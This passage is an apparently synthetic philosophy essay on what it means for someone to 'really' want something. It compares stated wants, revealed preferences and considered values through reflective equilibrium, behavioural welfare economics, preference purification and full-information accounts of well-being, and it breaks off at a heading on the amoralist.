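# What people really want: stated wants, considered values and the reach of moral epistemology

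## What it means to say that someone really wants something

People often say they want one thing and choose another, and some of them come to value a third thing once they have thought about it. A claim about what a person *really* wants gives one of these more authority than the others. Philosophers make such claims when they argue about what makes a life go well, economists when they ask whether a policy leaves people better off, and software designers when they build recommender systems, which rank items by predicting how each user will respond to them. Whoever decides which want is the real one also decides which of a person's words or actions others may set aside.

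Telling someone that she doesn't really want the thing she keeps choosing usually suggests that the choice was a mistake, and judging it a mistake requires a standard. One place to look for that standard is moral epistemology, the study of how moral beliefs can be justified or known. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Epistemology, Moral*, divides the field into questions about whether we know anything about morality, how we know it, and what we know. He considers it a central challenge to understand what grounds people might have for their confidence in at least some of their moral opinions. It is not obvious whether moral epistemology can also supply grounds for claims about what people want.

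### One reader, three wants

A news app asks a reader what she would like to see, and she says in-depth reporting. Over the next month she mostly opens angry political posts. She then spends a week thinking about the habit, and says she wants less news altogether.

Her answer to the app is a stated want, meaning what a person says she wants when asked. The posts she opens support a revealed preference, which an observer infers from a person's choices. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines revealed preferences as tastes that rationalise a person's observed actions, and contrasts them with normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. The verdict at the end of the week may be a considered value, which is what a person thinks is worth wanting after adequate information and reflection.

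Her verdict at the end of the week is only a candidate for a considered value, because it is still something she says. If she spent the week exhausted, or read a single alarming article about screen time, it may be just a second stated want. The revealed preference needs similar care, because the app's log records only openings, and the observer infers the preference from them. Those openings mostly show how she chose between one post and the next, so they are only indirect evidence of whether she would rather have closed the app, which is what her verdict is about.

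In this story all three differ. Any two of them could also agree against the third:

- Suppose the week's thought had brought her back to in-depth reporting. Her stated want and her considered value would then agree, and most observers would call the angry posts a lapse.
- Suppose she had asked for political posts, opened political posts, and turned against them only after thinking. Nothing the app asked or logged beforehand would have shown a conflict.
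- Suppose she helps to run a local campaign, and said "in-depth reporting" because it sounded respectable. On reflection she decides that the angry posts tell her what her neighbours are worked up about, and that this is worth her evenings. Her clicks and her considered value agree, and the survey answer was the misleading part.

Much discussion of the subject assumes that people's behaviour reflects temptation and their words reflect their better selves, so the campaigner is easy to forget. A designer who trusted her words over her clicks would get her wrong. The view that considered values should always take priority is a substantive one and needs an argument. A week of reflection can also produce guilt, or a resolution that has little to do with the person who made it.

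### How moral beliefs get their support

Moral epistemology faces a similar problem because people's moral judgements conflict with one another and vary with their circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* notes that people can agree that capital punishment deters nobody and still disagree about whether it is ever justified. Some conclude from such disputes that there are no moral facts to know. Others reply that the two sides may disagree about non-moral facts, or that something may have distorted their judgement. For example, a person facing execution or set on revenge may be unable to view the death penalty objectively.

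Philosophers also disagree about where moral knowledge starts. According to *Metaethics* (Finlay, 2012), some hold that we know general principles immediately and apply them to situations, while others hold that we have immediate intuitions about particular actions and derive principles from these by abstraction. An intuition in this sense is a judgement that a person does not infer from other beliefs.

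Reflective equilibrium is a method of revising general principles and particular judgements in light of each other. The political philosopher John Rawls named it, and in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) he starts from considered judgements, which people make under conditions favourable to judging well. He leaves out judgements that people make with hesitation, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The person judging needs the ability, the opportunity and the desire to get it right, and she may reach her judgement by reasoning as well as by intuition. Rawls is writing about justice, but he says that his criteria resemble those for considered judgements of any kind, so there is some reason to apply them to judgements about what is worth wanting. The reader's judgement of her news habit would fail these criteria if she made it at midnight, furious after the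 tenth post, but might meet them if she made it after a quiet week.

Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, agrees with excluding judgements made in the heat of the moment but objects to excluding hesitant ones. He imagines firmly believing that the state should protect its citizens from terrorism, while believing less firmly in privacy, limits on detention and public trials. If he discarded the weaker beliefs, the firm one would permit almost any breach of civil rights. The reader may similarly be certain that a citizen should keep up with events, and have only a faint sense that her evenings have got worse and that she remembers little of what she reads. If she excluded the faint judgements, she would conclude that she should keep up with events without having weighed the reasons against it.

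The next stage is adjustment. Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the method after Rawls, describes it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* as working back and forth among judgements about cases, the principles that seem to govern them, and the theoretical considerations that bear on both. We may revise any of these. Equilibrium requires that the beliefs be consistent and that some of them support or explain others.

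Daniels gives an example from medicine. Many people start with the principle that doctors should ignore morally irrelevant traits when they ration treatment, and they count both race and age as such traits. But age, unlike race, changes for everyone. If a health service applies a rule that treats the old differently from the young across whole lifetimes, each person gets the same deal in the end, which is never true of a rule that treats races differently. So a person may revise the principle to allow rationing by age under some conditions, but not by race. Daniels calls this kind of change a moral surprise. The reader could have revised her own principle in the same way during her week. She begins with "a responsible citizen follows the news", then thinks of a friend who reads almost none of it and runs the local school board well. She cannot bring herself to call the friend irresponsible,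 so she ends with a weaker principle about knowing enough for the decisions in which she has a part, which makes it reasonable to want less news.

How far such revision goes depends on what a person considers. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she makes the views she already has fit together. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also tests them against rival principles, the arguments for those principles, and background theories about people and society. Rawls compares the descriptive side of this work to linguistics, where a grammar describes a native speaker's ability to recognise well-formed sentences. But Daniels points out that once linguists have found the grammar behind someone's speech, nobody asks whether she *ought* to have that grammar, whereas people do ask whether she ought to hold her ethical principles. He therefore thinks only the wide version can justify anything.

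"She really wants less news" could describe a want she already has, obscured by some noise, or it could be a judgment about what she has good reason to want. Many arguments about real wants shift from one reading to the other, but a method that works well for one may work poorly for the other.

The method also has known weaknesses. Rawls asks whether a reflective equilibrium exists, whether it is unique, and whether anyone can reach it. He allows that the starting judgements or the course of reflection may affect which equilibrium a person reaches, but he declines to speculate. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, which has replaced Daniels's, adds the objection that a belief does not gain credibility just because someone holds it firmly. For example, a conviction that morality sometimes requires random killing could meet every criterion for a considered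 judgement. The entry also cites a study in which the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, whose expertise did not make them less susceptible.

Defenders answer that exposure to rival theories and arguments should weed out most bad starting points, and that a scientist who begins with an unshakeable belief in creationism will also reach bad conclusions. This seems a fair defence of the method in ethics. They can also accept that two people, or one person at two times, might reach different equilibria with equal justification. This is harder to accept about wants, because "really" suggests a single answer. If the reader would end up wanting less news if she thought first about her evenings, but better news if she thought first about her duties, the method does not establish which she really wants.

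### Three ways to ground a claim about wants

Moral epistemology might bear on such claims in three quite separate ways.

The boldest view defines a person's real wants as whatever good moral reasoning would leave her wanting. If the reader reasons well and ends up wanting less news, then she really wanted less all along, whatever she clicked on. A defender of this view would have to show that good reasoning reaches a definite conclusion, which Rawls would not assume even for justice, and that it produces a want rather than only a judgment. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) borrows David Hume's sensible knave, who understands what justice is, admits that his own attitude is unjust, and asks why that should matter to him. Railton concludes that saying what someone values is different from saying how things measure up against a standard he recognises as genuine. Likewise, the reader could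 judge that in-depth reporting is the better journalism and still not want to read any.

Another difficulty is that much of what the reader has to decide, such as how to spend an evening, is hardly a moral question in the ordinary sense. Railton observes that even a person's highest values need not be moral ones, since otherwise pets and mementos would acquire moral value whenever somebody prized them above everything else. The definition becomes more plausible if "moral reasoning" covers all reasoning about what is worth wanting, but it then depends less on anything specific to morality.

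A more modest claim is that something else determines what the reader really wants, and moral epistemology supplies evidence of it through the judgements she forms under good conditions. For this to work, her considered judgements would have to match her real wants more reliably than her first answers or her clicks do. Economists have a comparable project. *How Are Preferences Revealed* lists five things that make a gap between revealed and normative preferences more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose effects fall at different times. Passive choice applies to a reader whose app puts the next post in front of her. The paper also discusses six approaches that together help to identify normative preferences, including reported preferences, informed preferences and the decisions people make when they have to choose actively.

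Nothing on that list requires a moral belief. Rawls's conditions may be useful evidence about wants only because calm and well-informed people judge most things better. It is also hard to check how accurate the sources are, because nobody has independent access to the reader's real wants. Behaviour provides a partial test. Railton says we would disbelieve someone who claimed to value honesty but never felt the slightest urge to act honestly when it was easy. Similarly, if the reader says she wants less news but never puts the phone down early, her claim starts to look doubtful.

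Evidence about what someone wants differs from evidence about what others should do for her. In *Justice After Identity*, a draft paper on language models and fairness, Neuman (2026) treats human preferences as evidence about how an AI system should behave, but not as the final standard, because they can be misinformed or adapted to oppressive conditions. He suggests reflective equilibrium as one model for assessing them. Even if he is right, a preference that fails the assessment might still be what the person wants.

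The last possibility is that behaviour has no clear meaning without assumptions that moral epistemology supplies. The reader's month of clicks could mean that she wants to be angry. It fits equally well with her wanting in-depth reporting but giving in to impulse at night, or with her wanting to understand her opponents and believing that angry posts are the place to do it. An observer needs an assumption about her beliefs to identify the third explanation, and an assumption about which of her actions were mistakes to choose between the first two. The latter assumption is normative because it concerns what is rational or worth wanting, which observation alone cannot establish. Some economists make such an assumption openly when they reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on had they reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects that this procedure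 pictures a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

Defending this third claim requires showing that further observation could not replace the assumption, and that moral epistemology can justify one assumption over its rivals. Showing that every interpreter makes some assumption is not enough. The assumptions might also belong to the theory of rational choice and have nothing to do with morality.

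A person can reject the definition, doubt the evidence, and still think that nobody can read wants off clicks without a judgement of value.

### Five positions

How much is left for moral epistemology to work out depends on what makes a want someone's real want. There are five main positions on this.

1. A person's actual choices and desires are the standard, and there is no truer want behind them.
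2. A better-informed self decides: the real want is an idealised preference, what she would want, or would want her actual self to want, under improved conditions such as full information.
3. Her own endorsement decides, often through a second-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to have or to act on.
4. What is good settles what she really wants, even where she would neither choose it nor endorse it.
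5. Wants are constructed, so that asking her, offering her a choice and giving her a week to think each help to produce the want they seem to uncover.

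## The view that actual choices and desires are the standard

The simplest of the five positions is that the news reader's actual choices and present desires determine what she wants, so nobody has to guess what she would want after a better week. Economists have done the most to develop this view, and for them it began partly as a rule about method.

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could study what shoppers buy without first making claims about what goes on in their heads. If a shopper takes one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she took. To be consistent, she must never take the other basket when she can afford the first. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, describes how later theorists built on this idea. If a person's choices are consistent in the required way, stable over time and independent of context,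 an economist can attribute to her a complete and transitive ranking of her options. Completeness means that for any two options she either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if she ranks *a* at least as high as *b*, and *b* at least as high as *c*, she also ranks *a* at least as high as *c*.

Welfare economists then use this ranking to measure how well off she is. In *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) connect this step with consumer sovereignty, the principle that each person is the best judge of what makes them better off. One good reason for the principle is that the reader knows things about her own evenings that no planner knows. Another is that a planner who overrules her has blind spots of his own and usually doesn't suffer the consequences if he is wrong.

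The economist Robin Hanson argues that moral choices express preferences too, so judging what people want by their choices does not leave out their views about how they ought to act. Someone who gives up a Saturday to sit with a sick uncle shows how much she wants to do right by him, compared with the other things she could have done. Someone who professes the duty but never visits shows that it carries little weight against her other wants. If this is right, a person's moral views are already among her wants, with whatever weight she gives them in practice, and an observer has no separate moral self to consult.

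Philosophers who hold a version of this view usually talk about desires instead of choices, and the standard objection is that people desire things that do them no good. Suppose the reader opens a post because she thinks it is about her daughter's school closing, but it is about a school in another town. One response is to discount her desire to open it, because she would have lost that desire with better information. Chris Heathwood, who defends actual desires against idealised ones, thinks this correction is unnecessary. On his account, she wanted to open the post only as a means to something she wanted for its own sake, which had to do with her daughter. Only the desire for that further thing matters, and opening the post did nothing to satisfy it, so the theory never implied that opening it was good for her.

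A similar explanation applies to harmful desires. If a man gets something he wants for its own sake and it ruins his health, it also frustrates many other desires he has or will have. Getting it was good for him in one respect but bad on balance, and his actual desires are enough to explain both. This seems a good answer when false beliefs cause the problem. It works less well for a person who has never heard of something she would have loved, because she has no desire for it that could be frustrated.

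### Evidence of a want, or the want itself

Heathwood relies on desires that lie behind choices, while Samuelson wanted to do without them. "Actual choices are the standard" can therefore mean either that choices are good evidence of what people want or that choosing something is all there is to wanting it. Clicks can mislead an observer on the first reading, just as survey answers can, but on the second they can't, because an engagement log would simply be a record of the reader's wants.

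The economist Amartya Sen objected to the stronger claim. In one of his stories, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says he would have taken the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one.

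If choice constitutes preference, the friend is right. But most people will think that the first boy would have taken the small apple out of good manners while wanting the large one. Sen calls this sort of motive "commitment", in which a person acts on a principle even when he expects to be worse off for it. Sen pointed out that if every choice reveals a preference by definition, nobody, egoist or saint, can choose against his preferences. We would then learn nothing about people from the claim that they choose what they want.

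A defender of revealed preference could redescribe the options. Perhaps the boy prefers taking the small apple politely to taking the large one rudely, and he got a third thing, a small apple left over by a rude friend. The redescription is fair, but to arrive at it an observer would have to know that manners matter to the boy, which can't be learned just from seeing which apple he picks up.

Sen's story also limits what follows from Hanson's claim. The boy's restraint shows how he weighs manners against apples, but not that the small apple is better for him or that he would enjoy it more. Heathwood allows for this by distinguishing what disposes a person to act from what genuinely attracts her, and he counts only the latter towards her well-being. Someone who reads the council minutes out of duty wants to read them only in the sense that she is disposed to do it.

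The remaining claim, that choices are evidence of what people want, is much easier to defend. Choices are often better evidence than words because choosing usually means giving something up, but there are formal limits on what anyone can infer from choices.

### When choices conflict

Choices are harder to use even as evidence when they change with circumstances that don't seem to matter. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, by the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, describes an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. Some chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others were given a mug and said at which prices they would sell it back. Students in both groups went home with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers.

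Lecouteux and Mitrouchev use a better-known case, in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. When Tversky and Kahneman offered 152 people a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% took the certain option. Another 155 people saw the same options described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain loss of 400.

Each person saw only one version, so these experiments don't show anyone contradicting themselves. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, the framing must have changed what some people chose. It doesn't follow that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

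Many behavioural economists respond by treating some of the conflicting choices as mistakes. They try to work out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned without error, and use these purified preferences to measure her welfare. Sometimes this is straightforward. For example, energy suppliers sell the same product on different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Even Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accept that it may be reasonable to call this a mistake, since people would presumably rather pay less for the same thing.

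The Allais paradox is less straightforward. In one situation, people choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another, they choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first situation and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the second.

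Expected utility theory values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Let *u* be the utility of $500,000, *v* the utility of $2,500,000, and zero the utility of nothing. Choosing the certain $500,000 implies that *u* is greater than 0.10*v* + 0.89*u*, which means that 0.11*u* is greater than 0.10*v*. Choosing the chance of $2,500,000 in the other situation implies that 0.10*v* is greater than 0.11*u*. No utilities satisfy both inequalities, so under the theory one of the choices must be given up, though the theory doesn't determine which.

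In one proposal for purifying such choices, a doctor must decide for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The doctor estimates how far the answers depart from expected utility theory in their treatment of probabilities and losses, then recalculates as if the patient had treated both correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden question whether the patient made an error. People who face the Allais choices have just been told the exact probabilities, so it is hard to believe they got them wrong. The critics accept that a doctor who has to decide something may correct the answers this way, but they object to the claim that the patient had the corrected preferences all along.

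The statistician Leonard Savage, who had proposed the axioms, made the inconsistent choices himself when he first saw the problem. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets, reconsidered his preferences, and changed his mind about the second situation. This looks a lot like reflective equilibrium, with Savage revising a particular judgement to fit a principle. Someone less attached to the principle could have revised the principle instead.

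### Joe and the perfect reasoner

The argument against purification centres on an example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the best-known advocates of nudging people towards better choices. They imagine a cafeteria director who knows that customers tend to take whatever she displays most prominently. They say she can't just give customers what they would have chosen anyway, because there is no such thing, and should instead arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". They treat a decision as bad if the customer wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

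Suppose a customer called Joe picks cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. The director wants to know which he would prefer if he reasoned without error. That preference can guide her only if it stays the same however she arranges the counter. Thaler and Sunstein therefore have to assume that it is stable, but Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden find no defence of this assumption in Thaler and Sunstein's work.

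To test it, the critics imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows everything about what cake does to the body and how much he would enjoy it. The critics ask whether he would still be more likely to take the cake if it were at the front.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a form of purification, understands a preference as a judgement about which option is better all things considered. If so, SuperReasoner can't consistently judge the cake better merely because it is at the front. But SuperReasoner may not be able to work out which option is better, because health and pleasure both matter to him and there may be no formula for weighing one against the other. He still has Joe's feelings, so he feels drawn to whatever is in front, and it is hard to name a principle of sound reasoning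 that he breaks by following that feeling.

If a fully rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, arbitrarily if need be, and nobody could say that this ranking was hidden in Joe. So removing Joe's errors may not leave him with one preference that holds in every context. A purifier who assumes that it will is picturing a rational agent inside Joe who has settled preferences but cannot act on them because of Joe's faulty psychology.

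The argument shows only that the perfect reasoner *could* lack a settled preference, and Joe might turn out to have one. A purifier can accept that he might lack one about cake, but she then needs a way to tell people who have a settled preference from people who don't.

In his comment on the paper, Hausman describes a Joe who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. To Hausman, it seems obvious that this Joe really prefers fruit, and that we can tell this from his concerns and regrets without supposing an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply by adding detail to the story. Their Joe cares about his health and looks, but he also thinks that life's small pleasures matter and that a person can stick too slavishly to his resolutions. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror thinking about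 his waistline, but if he had been unable to afford it in the cafeteria, he would have regretted having the fruit instead.

Each side seems right about a different version of Joe. If Joe condemned the cake in nearly every mood, including while eating it, calling it a mistake would be reasonable. But if his judgement keeps changing, Infante and colleagues note, asking him which context best represents his true self won't help if that answer changes too. They add that psychologists can explain his behaviour by how the display directs his attention. Labelling one pattern of attention correct and the others mistaken adds nothing to that explanation. Oliver, who works on social policy at the London School of Economics, calls blaming inconsistency on individual mistakes an "error error", because a planner can't tell which choice is wrong and the person may think neither is.

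### Purification without an inner agent

Purification may not need the inner agent. Philosophers distinguish procedural rationality, which concerns how a person arrives at her attitudes, from structural rationality, which concerns only whether those attitudes fit together. For example, if Joe intends to stay healthy, and believes that this requires choosing fruit and that the choice is up to him, structural rationality requires him to intend to choose fruit. A later defence of purification defines Joe's purified preferences as those of a hypothetical Joe who meets all such requirements while differing as little as possible from the actual Joe. The hypothetical Joe is a standard of comparison, so no process inside the actual Joe has to produce the purified preferences.

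This meets the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't settle which of Joe's attitudes should change. He could become coherent by giving up either the cake or his intention to stay healthy, and the two changes are equally small. Defenders can break the tie by drawing on common knowledge that health is usually good for people, and by treating purified preferences as evidence of Joe's welfare instead of what his welfare consists in. That is a reasonable way to decide what to do for Joe, but it relies on something outside his own attitudes, so anyone who uses it no longer treats those attitudes as the whole standard.

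Thoma argues that the difficulty is general. She grants that people ought to have complete, transitive preferences, and that purified preferences are the ones a person ought to have. Her example is someone comparing three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

She prefers D to C for its size and commute, E to D for its size and surroundings, and C to E for its commute and surroundings. These preferences are circular, so she has to change at least one, but she may not be able to work out which from the theory or her own rough desires. Thoma calls it a fallacy to infer that because someone ought to have precise preferences, there is already a precise fact about what she ought to prefer. Until she makes up her mind, there may be no such fact to measure. An economist can respond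 by accepting an incomplete ranking. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel do roughly this. They set aside choices made with impaired reasoning, then rank two options only if the person's choices between them don't vary with context.

### Four axioms that cannot all hold

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's framework makes the conflict more exact. They define a context as the features of a situation that influence a choice but are irrelevant to what is better for the person, and they state four axioms:

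1. Normative individualism: one option can be better than another for someone only if he would choose it in at least one context, and it must be better if he would choose it in all of them.
2. Choice context-independence: what he chooses doesn't vary with context.
3. Normative context-independence: what is better for him doesn't vary with context.
4. Consumer sovereignty: in every context, what is better for him is what he chooses there.

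If Joe took fruit wherever it stood on the counter, the first two axioms would imply the others. Fruit would always be better for him, and his choices would show it. But Joe's choice depends on the placement, so the second axiom is false of him and the last two conflict. Consumer sovereignty implies that cake is better for him when cake is at the front and that fruit is better when fruit is at the front, which the third axiom rules out.

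*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents a version of these axioms as an impossibility result. Purifiers have to keep normative context-independence and give up consumer sovereignty, and the paper finds limited justification for this when behaviour depends on context. It concludes only that a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent behaviour might be impossible. That caution seems right. The axioms allow purification but don't determine which preferences it should produce. "Fruit is always better for Joe" and "cake is always better for Joe" both satisfy the first and third axioms, because Joe chooses each food in some context.

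The definition of context also contains a judgement. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev imagine a voter choosing a candidate whose team artificially boosts his visibility online. The theorist decides that the visibility is irrelevant to the vote and that the manipulation is relevant. The voter may disagree on either point, in which case choices the theorist calls inconsistent may seem sensible to him.

### Opportunity, values and the reasons to defer

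Sugden proposes giving up the search for hidden preferences. He thinks economists should ask whether people have the opportunity to get what they may turn out to want, and leave the choosing to them. A person can treat her past, present and future choices as her own even if they are inconsistent. Sugden also wants economists to advise citizens instead of a benevolent planner. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* suggests that citizens who know their choices depend on context might still want public officials to respect those choices.

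On this standard, an app that carries both the angry posts and the in-depth reporting is better than one that drops either, and nobody has to decide which the reader really prefers. But suppose she asks in the afternoon for the app to lock itself at ten every night. Granting her request would reduce her opportunities, because she would want to use the app at eleven. The standard also gives little reason to object to a firm that influences her without her noticing. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2026), Lecouteux and Mitrouchev therefore propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, in which a choice isn't automatically authoritative if the person doesn't know what is influencing it.

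The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius argue that policy meant to improve people's well-being should promote what those people themselves see as good for them, which might be pleasure for one person and excellence for another. This covers people's values but not all their preferences, since the reader may prefer the next angry post to the one after it without thinking that either affects how well her life is going. They call the view "pragmatic" subjectivism because it doesn't depend on a subjective theory of well-being. Even an official convinced that well-being consists in knowledge should not organise the reader's evenings around it if the reader sees things differently. But officials would have to find out what people value, and Joe may describe his values differently in front of the mirror.

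Haybron and Tiberius defend deference on the ground of respect for persons, which is plainly a moral reason. The case for consumer sovereignty looks less moral because it appeals to what individuals know about themselves. If a planner could predict more reliably than the reader which evenings she will be glad of, the planner could no longer defer to her on the ground that she is the best judge. Many people would still think the planner should leave her alone, and their reason would concern how she should be treated. Thoma notes that welfare economists defer either because they think a person's own attitudes constitute her well-being or because they want to respect her autonomy even if she judges badly. Lecouteux, in *Reconciling normative and behavioural economics*, argues that economists had implicitly been defending the sovereignty of the *autonomous* consumer, and that their current disputes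 are about what threatens autonomy.

So deference is a moral commitment in at least some of its forms, including the one that holds even when a planner is better informed. This doesn't make the reader's wants themselves a moral matter, since an economist can say that she prefers the angry post to the next one without any view about respect. He needs such a view once he adds that others should therefore give her the post, and moral epistemology could help to justify that claim. Hanson could reply that respect for the reader is one more preference, which some planners have and others lack. But then a planner who lacks it and overrules her has made no mistake by his own standards, and consumer sovereignty doesn't protect her from him.

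## The view that a better-informed self decides

People often want things because they don't know what those things are like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage is doomed. He also supposes that he has no desire to taste pineapple but would love it if he did. Marrying would not benefit her, and the pineapple would benefit him. This is a difficulty for anyone who measures well-being by people's current desires. Full-information accounts instead measure it by the desires people would have if they knew what their options were really like.

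The idea owes a lot to John Stuart Mill, who thought that people acquainted with two pleasures should judge which was better. Loeb (1995) notes that theories of this kind have survived many clever counterexamples, and attributes this partly to their intuitive appeal. The theories are usually about what is good for a person, but they also suggest a meaning for "really wants", because someone who gets what she asked for and hates it will often say that she never really wanted it.

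### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that "good" should mean "rational to desire", and that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the patient draws on the accepted science of her day, facts supported by public evidence, and logic. She vividly and repeatedly pictures every piece of this information that could change a particular desire. Brandt calls this value-free reflection because nobody tells her what to value.

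Suppose an angry post once alerted the news reader to something important, and she has opened such posts ever since in the hope of finding another. She now reviews the last three hundred and finds that only two told her anything she used. She recalls this each time she reaches for the phone. Brandt counts her desire to open the posts as irrational if it then fades, and as rational if it stays as strong as ever, even if her friends think it silly.

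According to the publisher's description of Brandt (1992), a collection of his essays, Brandt's approach differs from Rawls's in that it does not rely on moral intuitions. Cognitive psychotherapy starts from a person's desires instead of her judgements, so if it works, it identifies her rational desires without moral epistemology.

Adrian Piper doubts that Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy identifies rational desires at all. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, she distinguishes two readings of the test. On what she calls the democratic reading, any desire that survives the therapy counts as rational, whatever the reason. On the elite reading, a desire survives because the patient independently recognises that it is rational. Some people who know the accident statistics by heart are still terrified of flying, and on the democratic reading their terror is rational. The elite reading avoids this result,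 but then the therapy only detects a rationality that Brandt has yet to explain. Piper concludes that he has separated psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

Brandt defended his test as grounded in reality, since it counts a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure would *actually* diminish it. Piper replies in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* that "would" leaves the test hypothetical. This reply seems a bit hasty, because psychologists make checkable claims about what would happen to a phobia under treatment. Phobias pose a harder problem for Brandt, because whether a desire survives repetition depends partly on how easily it fades, which may have little to do with whether it is worth having.

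### Lonnie and his adviser

Railton replaces the repetition with advice. His example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which travellers often fail to notice. Milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse. Clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with the homesickness, though he would find them distasteful.

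Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of his own body, history and surroundings, and flawless reasoning about means and ends. Because Lonnie-Plus knows what the milk would do, he would want himself to want clear fluids, or at least to act as if he did, if he were in Lonnie's place. In general, something is good for a person *A* if it satisfies an interest that *A*'s fully informed self, *A+*, would pick out in this way.

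The wording is roundabout because what *A+* wants for himself would be a poor guide for *A*. *A+* already knows everything, so he has no use for more information, while *A* may badly need some. The news reader's informed self would not open the app, since she would learn nothing new from it, but it would be absurd to conclude that the actual reader should stay ignorant.

The informed self also has to allow for the actual person's weaknesses. Michael Smith illustrates this with Gary Watson's story of a squash player who has just lost so humiliatingly that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But the actual player will probably swing if he gets that close, so his rational self would want him to leave the court.

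Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that my informed self cannot want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want, so we have to say how I could rationally come to want it. While Lonnie still believes that milk will settle his stomach, a sudden desire for clear broth would make no sense given his beliefs. For him to come to want it rationally, somebody has to be able to tell him about dehydration. If Shemmer is right, what the adviser can reasonably recommend depends on what he could explain.

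Railton thinks clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie and his situation, not because Lonnie-Plus thinks they are. These facts, which Railton calls the reduction basis, are Lonnie's dehydration, his existing tastes and ability to acquire new ones, and the effects of the drinks he can get. Railton compares this to radioactive decay, where an ideally informed physicist would give some event a one-in-five chance because the physics makes the chance one in five. He adds that such facts explain why Tad, another dehydrated traveller, perks up after drinking the clear fluids he happens to want. Tad would have perked up even if he had picked them by luck.

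Lonnie's case is less decisive than it looks, because he wants the milk only to settle his stomach, so Heathwood's answer to cases of false belief applies. The pineapple is a better test, because wanting it may not depend on any existing desire.

The account also does not make a person's good depend on morality. Railton accepts that some people may be made in such a way that wrong or repulsive things are good for them. He would rather call those things immoral than deny that they could be part of anyone's good. Knowing exactly what is morally right would therefore not be enough to know what is good for Lonnie.

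### Smith's convergence claim

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argues that a person has a reason to do something if she would want herself to do it were she fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and she deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes making her desires more coherent and unified, a process Smith models on reflective equilibrium. Moral epistemology therefore has a role in his account that it lacked in Brandt's.

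Smith also thinks that reasons are the same for everyone. If the reader has a reason to keep a promise, all fully rational people would want her to keep it in those circumstances. This allows for differences in taste, because a person's likes are part of her circumstances. Ideal versions of a wine drinker and a beer drinker could agree that each should go where the drinks suit them. Smith counts moral reasons among those on which everyone would converge, and he accepts that if there were no convergence, there would be no such reasons.

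As evidence, he cites the agreement that moral argument has already produced, for example about slavery. This is fairly weak support, because the people who reached that agreement started with similar bodies, needs and attachments, and had been talking to each other for a long time. Railton expects people's interests to be alike wherever the underlying facts about them are alike. Such similar interests would produce the same agreement without implying anything about rational agents in general.

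In *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, Jaffro objects to the comparison behind accounts like Smith's, which treat being desirable somewhat like being red. On these accounts, a thing is red if normal observers see it as red under good conditions, and desirable if agents would desire it under ideal ones. Jaffro answers that a responsible person appreciates a reason in the light of many other moral considerations, and doesn't just react to an act as the eye reacts to a color. Smith can partly agree, since his ideal conditions include deliberation. But the more moral appreciation they include, the less his account explains morality in terms of something else.

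### The amoralist

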